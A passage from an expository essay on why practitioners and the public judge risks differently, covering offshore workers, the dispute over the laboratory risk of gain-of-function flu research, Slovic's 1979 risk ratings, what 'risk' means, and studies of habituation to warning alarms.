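Some of the workers' confidence may have reflected real improvements. After explosions and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, Britain required operators to submit a "safety case" setting out each installation's major hazards and how they would control them. A review by the safety regulator itself, HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, concluded that the rules were improving safety management and had made the industry's awareness of risk more focused. Operators had also made their own changes.

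Fleming, Flin and colleagues (1998), in *Risk Perceptions of Offshore Workers on UK Oil and Gas Platforms*, studied what predicted perceived risk in the same sample. They argue that a company needs to know how its workforce sees risk in order to build a culture in which each person takes responsibility for safety. According to the conference paper, organisational factors, such as management's commitment to safety, had the largest direct effect on how workers saw risk. Crews may feel safer after only hearing managers talk about safety, but they have better reason to if they see managers stop production to repair a valve.

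The survey did not include the public, so it cannot show whether platform workers see less risk than the public does, as chemical company managers do, or about as much, as loss-prevention managers do.

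## How virologists judge research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Nuclear and chemical staff usually answer surveys with a rating, which shows little about how they reached it. In virology, a practitioner and two outside experts published full calculations of the same risk. Both calculations started from the same accident records, but the practitioner's estimate was about 40 million times lower.

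Virologists have argued about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new properties. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. They wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild viruses. As *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* recounts, an American advisory board feared that the details would help someone make a weapon and held up publication until 2012. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United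 States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revived the dispute in 2014, and that October the American government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu or certain coronaviruses deadlier or easier to catch.

The government lifted its pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy.

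### Two calculations from the same records

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, supported the funding pause and roughly estimated the risk from work on a transmissible flu virus. Neither of them ran experiments of this kind.

Lipsitch and Inglesby began with the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories that handled especially dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. These laboratories had operated for a combined 2,044 years, which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby treat that as a minimum, because the 2,044 years include laboratories at other levels. They also used records from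 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work, or about one infection for every hundred people working full time for a year.

Next they needed an estimate of the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. A simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) suggested 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by 5% and by 60% gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. At that rate, one laboratory would cause a pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 years, and ten would cause one every 100 to 1,000 years.

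Finally, they estimated how many people a pandemic would kill. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill 1% to 60% of the people it infected. They estimated a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year. The figure of 2 million looks like a mistake. If 24% of 7 billion people caught the virus and 1% of them died, the toll would be about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000 much better.

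Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, answered that an average for American laboratories does not reflect the safeguards in his own. He started with the same 2004–2010 records and lowered the estimated risk in several steps, which the table lists with their sizes. The second reduction is implicit in his arithmetic, because he switched from a rate per laboratory to a rate per person and then counted the ten people with access to his facility.

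| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Divides the risk by about |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he assumes fewer than one instead of four | 4 |
| Ten people have access, compared with an average of 34 in the American records | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after a possible exposure | 5 |
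| Vaccinated and treated people give off less virus | 100 |
| A worker in quarantine meets one person at most, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not to people | 2 |

The first five reductions bring the chance of an infection at Fouchier's facility below one in a million per year, about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate. The other three make onward spread from an infected worker 20,000 times less likely than those two had assumed. Fouchier concluded that an infection with onward spread would happen far less often than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible, given that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

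The two sides therefore disagree about infection, and even more about onward spread. With Fouchier's infection rate and Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for onward spread, the risk would be between one in 20 million and one in 1.7 million a year. They also disagree about the damage. Fouchier thought a death rate near 60% unrealistic because mild cases of H5N1 go unrecorded. He also argued that viruses adapted to one species usually become weaker in others, as several vaccine strains have.

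### The rule of three

Fouchier inferred from a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years that the rate must be below 1 in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), objected that a rare event could easily not occur over such a period. They applied a standard correction, often called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n when there are no cases in n laboratory-years.

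The rule follows from a short calculation. If the chance of an infection is p in each laboratory-year, the chance of n laboratory-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is about 3, so if the rate is higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record is below 5%. At a rate of 1/n, which Fouchier treated as the ceiling, the chance is 37%, and at twice that rate it is still 14%.

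The upper bound for 2,044 laboratory-years is 0.15% a year, three times Fouchier's ceiling and not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started from. Even 0.15% is too low, because many of those years come from laboratories that worked only on bacteria or at containment levels other than 3. If level 3 virology laboratories accounted for a quarter of the total, the bound would be about 0.6%. Fouchier acknowledged the problem with containment levels but used the full total.

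He also said that researchers had studied flu transmission for a decade without a recorded infection, and that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work on bird flu. Six laboratories working for ten years would make 60 laboratory-years, and having no infections in that time is compatible with any rate up to 5% a year per laboratory. One person's accident-free career is a much shorter record.

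The true rate could be far below the upper bound. Fouchier's safeguards are a good reason to expect a lower rate in Rotterdam than in an ordinary level 3 laboratory, but the accident records are not enough to determine how much lower.

### Whether the safeguards multiply

Fouchier had no data on how much his biosafety cabinets and training reduced the risk, so he assumed a tenfold reduction, which he called conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the figure was arbitrary. They agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for the extra safeguards, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much.

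They also thought he had counted some protection twice. Many of the workers counted in the 0.2% rate already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the recorded infections largely occurred despite both. They estimated from clinical studies that a vaccine and an antiviral drug together make a patient perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, whereas Fouchier had assumed 100 times.

Multiplying the reductions is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and some could fail together. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Fouchier's figures for them, 5 and 100, multiply to a 500-fold reduction. But if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, neither safeguard helps in those cases, and the combined reduction is only about tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite an earlier review that found no identifiable direct cause for most laboratory infections, so unnoticed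 exposures are probably common.

A single mistake could bypass almost all of the safeguards. In three incidents at the CDC in 2014, staff sent anthrax, Ebola or bird flu material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or did not contain the dangerous pathogen. The recipients had no reason to take special precautions. If this happened with a virus from Rotterdam, the airtight cabinets, vaccinations and quarantine plan there would not protect anyone in the laboratory that received it.

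If the altered viruses spread less well in people than in ferrets, the research is less risky but also less useful. Fouchier said this was probably the case, though he had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and Lipsitch and Inglesby could find no new data to explain the change. They also pointed out that the experiments were supposed to show which wild viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of the altered strains would be dangerous in humans, the risk of the experiments would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, but health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

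Lipsitch and Inglesby end their reply with an argument from the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues. When a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter far more than the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's model is mistaken and that, if it is, the true risk is 0.01% a year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

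A few months later, Fouchier conceded some points to another critic, Lynn Klotz. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), he accepted that the factor of ten needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory. He did not accept that the CDC incidents affected his figures, because none of them had infected anyone. He also noted that many of the objections apply equally to work on natural pathogens, which few of his critics wanted to stop.

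Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is not credible, because it depends on a long series of safeguards working almost independently and makes no allowance for error in the model. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more defensible, but it describes an average laboratory working with all kinds of pathogens. They listed several reasons why it might be too high, including better containment and the possibility that a virus that spreads between ferrets would not spread between people.

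The exchange also shows how a practitioner can reach a low estimate. Fouchier knew things that outsiders did not, such as his staff's antibody levels and the air pressure in his cabinets. Where he had no data, he assumed large reductions in risk and considered those assumptions cautious. He declared that he worked in the field, received funding for it and held a patent on a related technique. These interests may have influenced his beliefs, or he may have been sincerely confident in procedures he had helped to design. His letters alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, or how virologists in general would estimate the risk.

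### Who signed the petitions

Many more scientists took sides in the summer of 2014, when two groups published rival petitions. The Cambridge Working Group called for a longer moratorium on experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens. Scientists for Science replied that the experiments were valuable and that existing review was sufficient. *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann, Moody and Light, 2017) examines what predicted the side that 378 signers chose.

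Edelmann and colleagues collected 19,257 papers by the signers. They used the lists of co-authors to identify who had worked together before the dispute, and they sorted the papers into eight specialities with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. They then used both kinds of information to estimate each person's probability of signing one petition over the other, adjusting for sex, country, career length and number of publications.

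Scientists who specialised in virology or immunology were much more likely to support continuing the research, as were, to a lesser degree, those in cellular biochemistry. These effects largely remained after the researchers accounted for collaborators' positions. Scientists in public health, evolutionary genetics and some other fields leaned towards a moratorium, but their speciality mattered much less after this adjustment. The best predictor of signing the Cambridge petition was having worked with other people who signed it.

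Edelmann and colleagues suggest that virologists and immunologists know the laboratory precautions better and so judge the risks acceptable. They doubt that money explains the pattern, because the great majority of the signers had no direct interest in gain-of-function research. But a virologist who never alters a flu virus may still worry that new rules will extend to her own experiments, or feel loyal to colleagues under attack. American scientists were similarly divided on nuclear waste, with physicists and engineers seeing less risk than biologists.

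A signature on a petition doesn't show how large the signer thinks the risk is. A virologist could accept Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures and still sign for Scientists for Science because she thinks the research will prevent a worse natural pandemic, while an epidemiologist who thinks an escape is extremely unlikely could sign for a moratorium because it could kill millions. The study also leaves out everyone who signed neither petition, and they may well have had milder views. Like the surveys of nuclear scientists, it can't separate the effect of working in a field from self-selection.

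Virologists do not all agree. In *An Avian H7N1 Gain-of-Function Experiment of Great Concern*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2014) attacked an experiment with another bird flu strain, responding to three distinguished virologists who thought the experiment's benefits outweighed its risks.

### Virologists' own case

In *Virology under the Microscope* (2023), Goodrum, Lowen, Lakdawala and many other working virologists argue that critics of their field have mixed up legitimate questions about laboratory safety with uncertainty about the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this has led to ill-informed condemnation of virology as a whole. They explain that gain-of-function methods are ordinary tools with many uses, describe the oversight American laboratories already have, and warn policymakers against losing research that leads to vaccines and antiviral drugs.

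The point about ordinary tools is strong, and critics partly accept it. A researcher who adapts a human virus to infect mice so she can test a drug on them gives the virus a new function without making it more dangerous to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby also found the term "gain of function" too broad, and said that almost all research on dangerous pathogens carries little or no risk of a pandemic. Their estimate of pandemic risk covers a very small part of virology, so a virologist who rates her own work as safe may not be contradicting them.

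The benefits of that small part are more disputed. CDC flu specialists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding mutations there that they recognized from the ferret experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knows whether such decisions help. The 2009 pandemic flu virus lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so officials relying on it might have focused on other viruses.

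### The survey on the origin of COVID-19

If COVID-19 came from a research accident, virologists' confidence in their precautions would seem less justified. For *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, anonymously surveyed 168 experts from 47 countries, including 74 virologists and 78 epidemiologists.

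On average, the experts gave a 77% probability that the virus passed naturally from animals to people and a 21% probability that it came from a research-related accident. One in five thought an origin other than natural spread was at least 50% likely. Virologists and epidemiologists did not differ significantly.

People with no stake in either field were similarly divided. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Covid Origins* (2024) reports the views of 54 "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. Ten of them considered a research accident the most likely cause of the pandemic. If virologists were protecting their field, their answers would probably differ more from those of outsiders.

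The disciplines did differ on the origin of the next pandemic. Among virologists, 96% expected it to be natural, compared with 85% of epidemiologists. About 3 of the 74 virologists and 12 of the 78 epidemiologists expected something else, in nearly all cases a research accident. This would be consistent with practitioners seeing less risk in their own field, but the difference comes from only a few respondents.

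The experts' answers also reveal little about how dangerous they thought the research was, because they were asked only which cause was more likely. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3% a year. Six laboratories doing transmission experiments would together have a 0.06% to 0.6% chance of causing one each year, according to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. Someone who accepted those figures would still expect the next pandemic to be natural.

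Only 15% of the invited experts gave usable answers, and some of those answers were careless. Wain-Hobson, in *Specialist Opinion* (2024), points to a check in the survey's technical annex. The questionnaire listed eight publications on the origin of COVID-19, one of which did not exist, and 33% of participants claimed to know the invented one. Such answers make the survey's averages less trustworthy, but virologists and epidemiologists were equally likely to give them, so the check gives no reason to think either group was less reliable than the other.

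### What the public thinks

No survey appears to have asked virologists and the public the same question about the risk of this research. The closest is a 2017 survey of 552 adults in the United States and Australia, which MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues (2020) describe in *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research*. They knew of no earlier study of the general public's views. The survey used flu gain-of-function experiments as an example of "dual-use" research, which is meant to do good but could also cause harm.

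Before the survey, 77% of participants had never heard of such research, but 63% rated the risk of a laboratory accident causing an epidemic as moderate or higher, including 29% who rated it high or very high. Only 36% thought the possible benefits outweighed the risk.

Participants then read background information and case studies and answered the same questions again. The share who rated the accident risk high or very high rose to 42%, and the share who found it unacceptable to engineer flu viruses rose from 28% to 44%. If their concern had come only from ignorance, the information should have reassured them instead. But reading a few pages about biosecurity problems is very different from working in a laboratory for years, and MacIntyre and colleagues acknowledge that the framing could have influenced the answers.

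The survey excluded 52 people who worked in medical research, infectious disease research or law enforcement because their jobs might bias them. It therefore cannot measure the gap between the public and virologists. The COVID-19 survey cannot measure it either, because its questions to experts were about the causes of pandemics, not the danger of particular experiments. Sex and education would probably account for part of any gap, since after reading the information, men and people with more education rated the risk of a laboratory accident lower than other participants did.

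## Whether experts and the public mean the same thing by "risk"

Practitioners and the public may judge risks differently partly because they mean different things by "risk". Practitioners may consider only how many people are likely to die, while the public also considers how terrible a disaster would be. The best-known evidence for this is an American study from the late 1970s, which included only 15 experts.

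### Thirty hazards and four groups

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein describe how four groups rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery, mountain climbing, spray cans and nuclear power. Three groups were lay people from the League of Women Voters, a student population, and the Active Club, a community service organization of business and professional people. The fourth was 15 people from across the United States who worked in risk assessment. They included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials, so most were not practitioners of the technologies on the list.

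Participants rated each item's risk of death across American society on a relative scale, giving the least risky item a 10. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items and compared them with each group's average ratings. Fox-Glassman and Weber later used the same scale.

| Group | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) | Correlation of ratings with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|
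| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

Annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' risk ratings and between 25% and 38% of that in the lay groups', as measured by the squared correlation. The experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky.

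The death figures for some hazards, such as handguns, were counts of actual victims. For nuclear power, the researchers had to rely on other people's calculations, which professional risk assessors may well have seen. The experts' ratings of nuclear power may therefore agree with the death figures partly because both drew on the same calculations.

Wright and colleagues point out that the experts also gave 26 of the 30 items higher risk ratings than any of the lay groups did. The scale could have produced this result, which seems to contradict the surveys in which nuclear and chemical staff gave lower ratings than the public. Motor vehicles killed about 50,000 Americans a year at the time. Someone who rates strictly by deaths, and who thinks the safest item kills 10 people a year, must rate motor vehicles at 50,000. Someone who goes by a general sense of danger may feel that 500 is already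 extreme. The experts used a much wider range of numbers than the other groups, so their higher ratings are not good evidence that they were more worried.

### How the researchers explained the difference

All four groups also scored the hazards on nine qualities, such as dread, voluntariness and control, and the groups' average scores were similar. But the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of these qualities. The experts may have recognised that a hazard was dreaded or involuntary without counting that as part of its risk.

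Slovic and his colleagues could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly (a multiple correlation of 0.95) from a few of their other answers: how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one, how much people dreaded the hazard, and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The researchers concluded that the experts treated risk as roughly the same thing as yearly deaths, while the lay groups meant something broader.

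The lay ratings may also have depended on whether people consent to a risk. Participants tended to see voluntary risks as better known and more controllable, though, so the effect of consent is hard to separate from the effects of knowledge and control.

In *Risk*, a guide to disputes about risk written for the US National Research Council, Fischhoff describes experts and lay people as "speaking different languages" and "solving different problems".

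Ebert and Durbach (2022) found a similar pattern among skiers. When judging risky activities, experienced skiers gave more weight than non-skiers to the fatality rate, and less to whether the person was doing the activity to benefit others, such as a charity. They also rated the activities as less dangerous overall, which greater attention to fatality rates doesn't explain by itself. But people ski for pleasure and mostly endanger themselves, so reactor engineers may think about risk differently.

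### Expected deaths and worst cases

Even in technical work, "risk" can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking), its probability, or its expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage (Hansson 2005, *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*). For example, if 200 divers each have a 0.1% chance of dying during an operation, the expected number of deaths is 0.2.

Risk analysts like to measure risk in expected deaths because they can add them up across different kinds of accident. But a catastrophe can add very little to the total if it is unlikely enough. Hansson quotes a 1985 calculation in which the worst reactor meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people and had a 1 in 100 million chance of happening at a given reactor in a year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, about 2% of the average harm from reactor accidents.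 An engineer who thinks this way can give almost no weight to the accident that most worries her neighbour, while accepting that it could happen.

Suppose hazard A kills 1,000 people every year, and hazard B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. B's expected toll is 100 deaths a year, so A is ten times worse by expected deaths, but B is a thousand times worse by worst case. If these were the only two items in Slovic's survey, someone who rated by expected deaths would give A a 100 and B a 10, while someone who rated by worst case would give A a 10 and B a 10,000. They would disagree about which hazard was riskier even though they agreed on all the facts.

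Many people probably use a mixture of the two. Someone who counts each death in a catastrophe as ten separate deaths would rate A and B as equal. Consent could also change the answer. If A kills only mountaineers and B would kill city residents who had no say, a person could reasonably think B worse despite its lower expected death toll.

The public isn't necessarily wrong to mean something other than expected deaths by "risk". Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. The expected toll is one death in both cases, but he argues there can be moral reasons to treat one as more serious. He also points out that expected deaths don't account for who bears a risk and who benefits from it.

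### Disagreements about the facts

Lay people also disagreed with the experts about what a nuclear accident would do, so different meanings of "risk" cannot explain all of their disagreement. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an American government assessment from 1975, had concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident at about 2,000,000 to 1 in any year with 100 reactors running. Some of this difference could also come from definitions, because prompt deaths exclude later cancers, which the respondents may have counted.

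Some people also thought a nuclear disaster was far more likely than the government did. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that opponents of nuclear power thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetimes and imagined hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths.

A rough calculation shows that people can disagree about a risk both because they expect different numbers of deaths and because they mean different things by "risk". On the government's figures, the worst credible nuclear accident adds about 0.002 expected deaths a year. An opponent who expects one accident every 50 years, with 500,000 deaths each time, expects 10,000 deaths a year, which is millions of times higher. She would disagree with the government even if both defined risk as expected deaths. But motor vehicles kill 50,000 people a year, so if she ranks nuclear power as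 riskier, as the League members and students did on average, she must also be giving weight to something other than expected deaths, such as dread or the size of the disaster.

### Weaknesses in the nine studies

By 2001 researchers had published eight more studies comparing experts with lay people. The experts included toxicologists, computer scientists, aquatic scientists and political risk analysts. Most of the studies reported that the experts saw less risk. Rowe and Wright nevertheless concluded from all nine that there was little evidence that experts judge risk differently, because the studies were too weak to show that expertise was the reason for the difference.

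One weakness of the study by Slovic and his colleagues was its unclear instructions. They asked participants to rate "risk" rather than estimate deaths, and Wright and colleagues argue that this allowed both experts and lay people to consider other qualities. The lay groups may not have realised that the researchers would compare their ratings with death statistics. Their lower correlations with those statistics therefore do not show that they knew less than the experts about how many people each hazard killed.

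Answers to direct questions about deaths support this criticism. When Wright and colleagues asked life insurance underwriters and students to estimate how often various events kill people, the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better on some comparisons between pairs of hazards, but the study did not find the large difference between experts and lay people seen in the 1979 study. The two studies used different experts and hazards, so the instructions may not be the only reason their results differ.

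Wright and colleagues think it very unlikely that the 15 experts had specialist knowledge of hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. A lawyer who works on chemical regulation may know no more about climbing accidents than a student. This lack of specialist knowledge could be why these experts gave higher ratings than the public, while experts in most other studies gave lower ones. A simpler explanation is that these experts used a wider range of numbers.

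Sex, education and income also confound comparisons between experts and the public, because expert groups usually contain more men, graduates and well-paid people, who tend to give lower risk ratings. Suppose men rate a hazard 3 on average and women rate it 4, whether or not they are experts. If 85% of the experts are men, the experts will average 3.15, while a public sample that is half men will average 3.5. There will be a gap of 0.35 even though expertise has no effect.

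Social position could explain part of the experts' low ranking of nuclear power. In the 1979 study, the business and professional people of the Active Club had no training in risk assessment, but they ranked nuclear power eighth, much lower than the other lay groups did. In Colorado and New Mexico, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues later found that business people's ratings of nuclear risks were much closer to scientists' than to the public's. Social position is less likely to explain why the experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely, because the Active Club's correlation with deaths was about the same as that of the other lay groups.

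### Sjöberg's argument about structure

Sjöberg disputes the idea that experts are objective and that dread and similar qualities affect only the public. In his view, the same beliefs and feelings go with high or low ratings in both groups, and how high the two groups rate a risk differs greatly only when the experts manage that risk.

If the structure is the same, experts and the public mean roughly the same thing by "risk", and the gap must have another cause. The exception for managed risks also counts against the idea that they mean different things. An engineer who equates risk with expected deaths should apply that definition to every hazard, whether or not her employer is responsible for it. She should rate rare disasters lower than the public does and common causes of death higher.

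Radiation experts' low ratings for reactors and high ratings for X-rays and radon fit both accounts. Sjöberg would expect experts who manage reactors to rate their risk as low, but people who define risk as expected deaths would give the same ratings. The food experts in Sjöberg's surveys are harder to explain by a difference in definition, because they differed from the public only on the risks they were responsible for. Different definitions would produce that result only if those risks also happened to be the more dreaded or catastrophic ones.

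Most of Slovic's experts did not manage reactors, yet they ranked the risk of nuclear power far lower than the lay groups did. The sample had only 15 people, so this is not strong evidence against Sjöberg's general claim, but it suggests that responsibility is not the only reason for a low rating.

Researchers could test the two explanations using pairs of equally deadly and equally dreaded hazards in which the experts manage only one. If experts and the public differ only in what they mean by "risk", the gap between their risk ratings should be about the same for both hazards. If Sjöberg is right, the gap should be much larger for the hazard the experts manage.

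### How much of the gap comes from meaning, and how to remove it

Differences in meaning could explain a large part of the gap between experts and the public when a question asks only about "the risk" of a rare and dreaded hazard such as nuclear power, although we can't calculate a percentage from the surveys. They explain much less when the question specifies an event. Finnish plant employees thought a serious accident less likely than the public did, which is hard to explain by the employees' preference for counting expected deaths. Fouchier and his critics were both trying to calculate the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic, and they arrived at very different numbers. Toxicologists in companies and universities also disagreed about whether a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in people, a question that does not contain the word "risk".

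A survey could remove most of the ambiguity by naming the event, the people it affects and the period. Instead of "How large is the risk from nuclear power?", it could ask, "What is the percentage chance that an accident at a nuclear plant in this country will kill at least 100 people in the next 20 years, counting later deaths from cancer?" It could then ask how many people such an accident would probably kill. Separate questions could ask how much people dread an accident and whether they find the risk acceptable.

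The period over which a risk is calculated can also change people's attitudes. Slovic and colleagues give the example of an American driver, who had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying on a single trip but about a 1% chance over 50 years of driving. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk had more favourable attitudes to seat belts than people who considered one trip at a time.

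Both groups would also need to answer in the same form. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. When the researchers instead said that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, the average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. If engineers answered one version and the public the other, they would appear to disagree hugely. Percentages are probably better than betting odds, since Wright and colleagues report that 29 of 36 students made better-calibrated forecasts with probabilities than with odds.

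Researchers could use questions like these to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. If engineers put the chance of the accident at 0.1% and the public puts it at 10%, they disagree about reactors. If both say 1% and expect the same number of deaths, but the public still rates nuclear power as much riskier, they disagree about what should count as risk.

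## Familiarity, habituation and long periods without an accident

When practitioners put the chance of an accident lower than the public does, a common explanation is that they have grown familiar with the danger. But "familiarity" can mean several things. Suppose a pressure alarm sounds a few times a month at a chemical plant. An operator may learn that it goes off at half the pressure that would burst the pipe. She may stop noticing it. She may notice it, remember 200 alarms and no burst pipe, and conclude that the pipe is safe. Or everyone at the plant may treat the alarm as normal, so that a new operator learns on his first day that nobody investigates it.

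An operator may work with a pressurised pipe whose alarm has sounded 200 times without harm. Learning about the pressure should make her estimate of the risk more accurate, but getting used to the alarm gives her no information about the pipe. The 200 harmless alarms are real evidence that the pipe is safe, though perhaps weaker evidence than she feels they are. A new operator doesn't have even that evidence from his own experience.

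### Knowing more facts

People who know more about a hazard tend to perceive less risk from it, as Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg found among Swedish nuclear plant employees. But the relationship is usually weak. Sjöberg puts the correlation at about 0.2, so differences in knowledge account for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk.

By a rough calculation, knowledge could explain less than half of the gap. In France, 28% of the public rated the risk from nuclear plants as low or very low, compared with 65% of the staff of the nuclear safety institute. Suppose the average staff member knows more about nuclear power than 98% of the public, which is about two standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation of 0.2 is entirely due to knowledge lowering perceived risk, and if attitudes follow a bell curve, that much extra knowledge would raise the share of low ratings from 28% to about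 43%. To reach 65%, the staff's average knowledge would have to be nearly five standard deviations above the public's.

The true effect of knowledge could be larger, because a short quiz measures knowledge badly, which weakens any correlation, and because very few members of the public know as much as a reactor engineer. It could also be smaller, because people who are already comfortable with a technology may read more about it. Some facts are also alarming, which may be why Belgian radiation professionals rated medical X-rays as riskier than the public did.

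### Responding less to a repeated hazard

Habituation is easiest to study where a warning repeats many times an hour. Road workers on foot spend their shifts among trucks and rollers that beep when they reverse. In many fatal accidents, the vehicle was moving slowly and its alarm was working, but the worker didn't react.

Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021), in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, recreated this situation in virtual reality. They asked 32 construction and engineering students to wear a headset and sweep debris off a road with a real broom, while watching for approaching vehicles. A street-sweeping machine repeatedly approached from behind with its alarm on, stopped a safe distance away and backed off. An eye tracker recorded when the students looked round. As the session went on, they let the machine come closer before they looked.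 If a student ignored it more than 11 times, the machine drove at them. In the first session, which lasted up to 20 minutes, 24 of the 32 students had a simulated accident.

Half of these students had never worked on a construction site, so the researchers repeated the experiment with people who had. Kim, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Road Construction Workers’ Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness*, recruited 35 road workers with an average of nearly five years' experience, all of whom had taken official safety training. Two dropped out with motion sickness. This time, anyone who ignored more than three of the last five approaches had a simulated accident, and 21 of the remaining 33 workers had one.

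The evidence of habituation was weaker among the workers. On average they too looked later as time passed, but the trend was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.075). It was significantly steeper in workers who scored high on a questionnaire about how badly they tolerate routine. Each extra point on the questionnaire's ten-point scale nearly doubled the odds of an accident, although with so few workers the true effect could be anywhere from about 1.2 times the odds to almost 4 times.

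Both experiments measured attention, not perceived risk. A worker who has stopped looking round might still rate reversing vehicles as "high risk" on a questionnaire. The participants' explanations also suggest that habituation wasn't the only reason they paid less attention. Workers who had an accident said they had noticed that the vehicle moved in a cycle and had decided it wouldn't hurt them. They inferred this from the lack of accidents so far, and they were right until the program changed the vehicle's behaviour.

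*Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* (Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot, 2025) measured feelings more directly. In the experiment, 160 people walked up to 15 times along a virtual plank several hundred feet above a street. Before each trip they rated their anxiety and excitement from 0 to 10. Over the trials they became less anxious and less excited and walked further out. People whose anxiety fell faster also tended to increase their risks faster, but their initial anxiety made no clear difference. The experiment cannot establish that losing anxiety made people bolder. The participants were also standing on a laboratory floor, so it was reasonable for them to become calmer.

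These results apply best to hazards that practitioners meet every day, such as alarms, small leaks and routine radiation doses, and poorly to a reactor meltdown or an escaped virus. Repeated exposure can't explain why an engineer gives a low estimate of the risk of a meltdown if she has never experienced one. Her estimate must come from something else, such as the absence of a meltdown so far.

### What a clean record is worth

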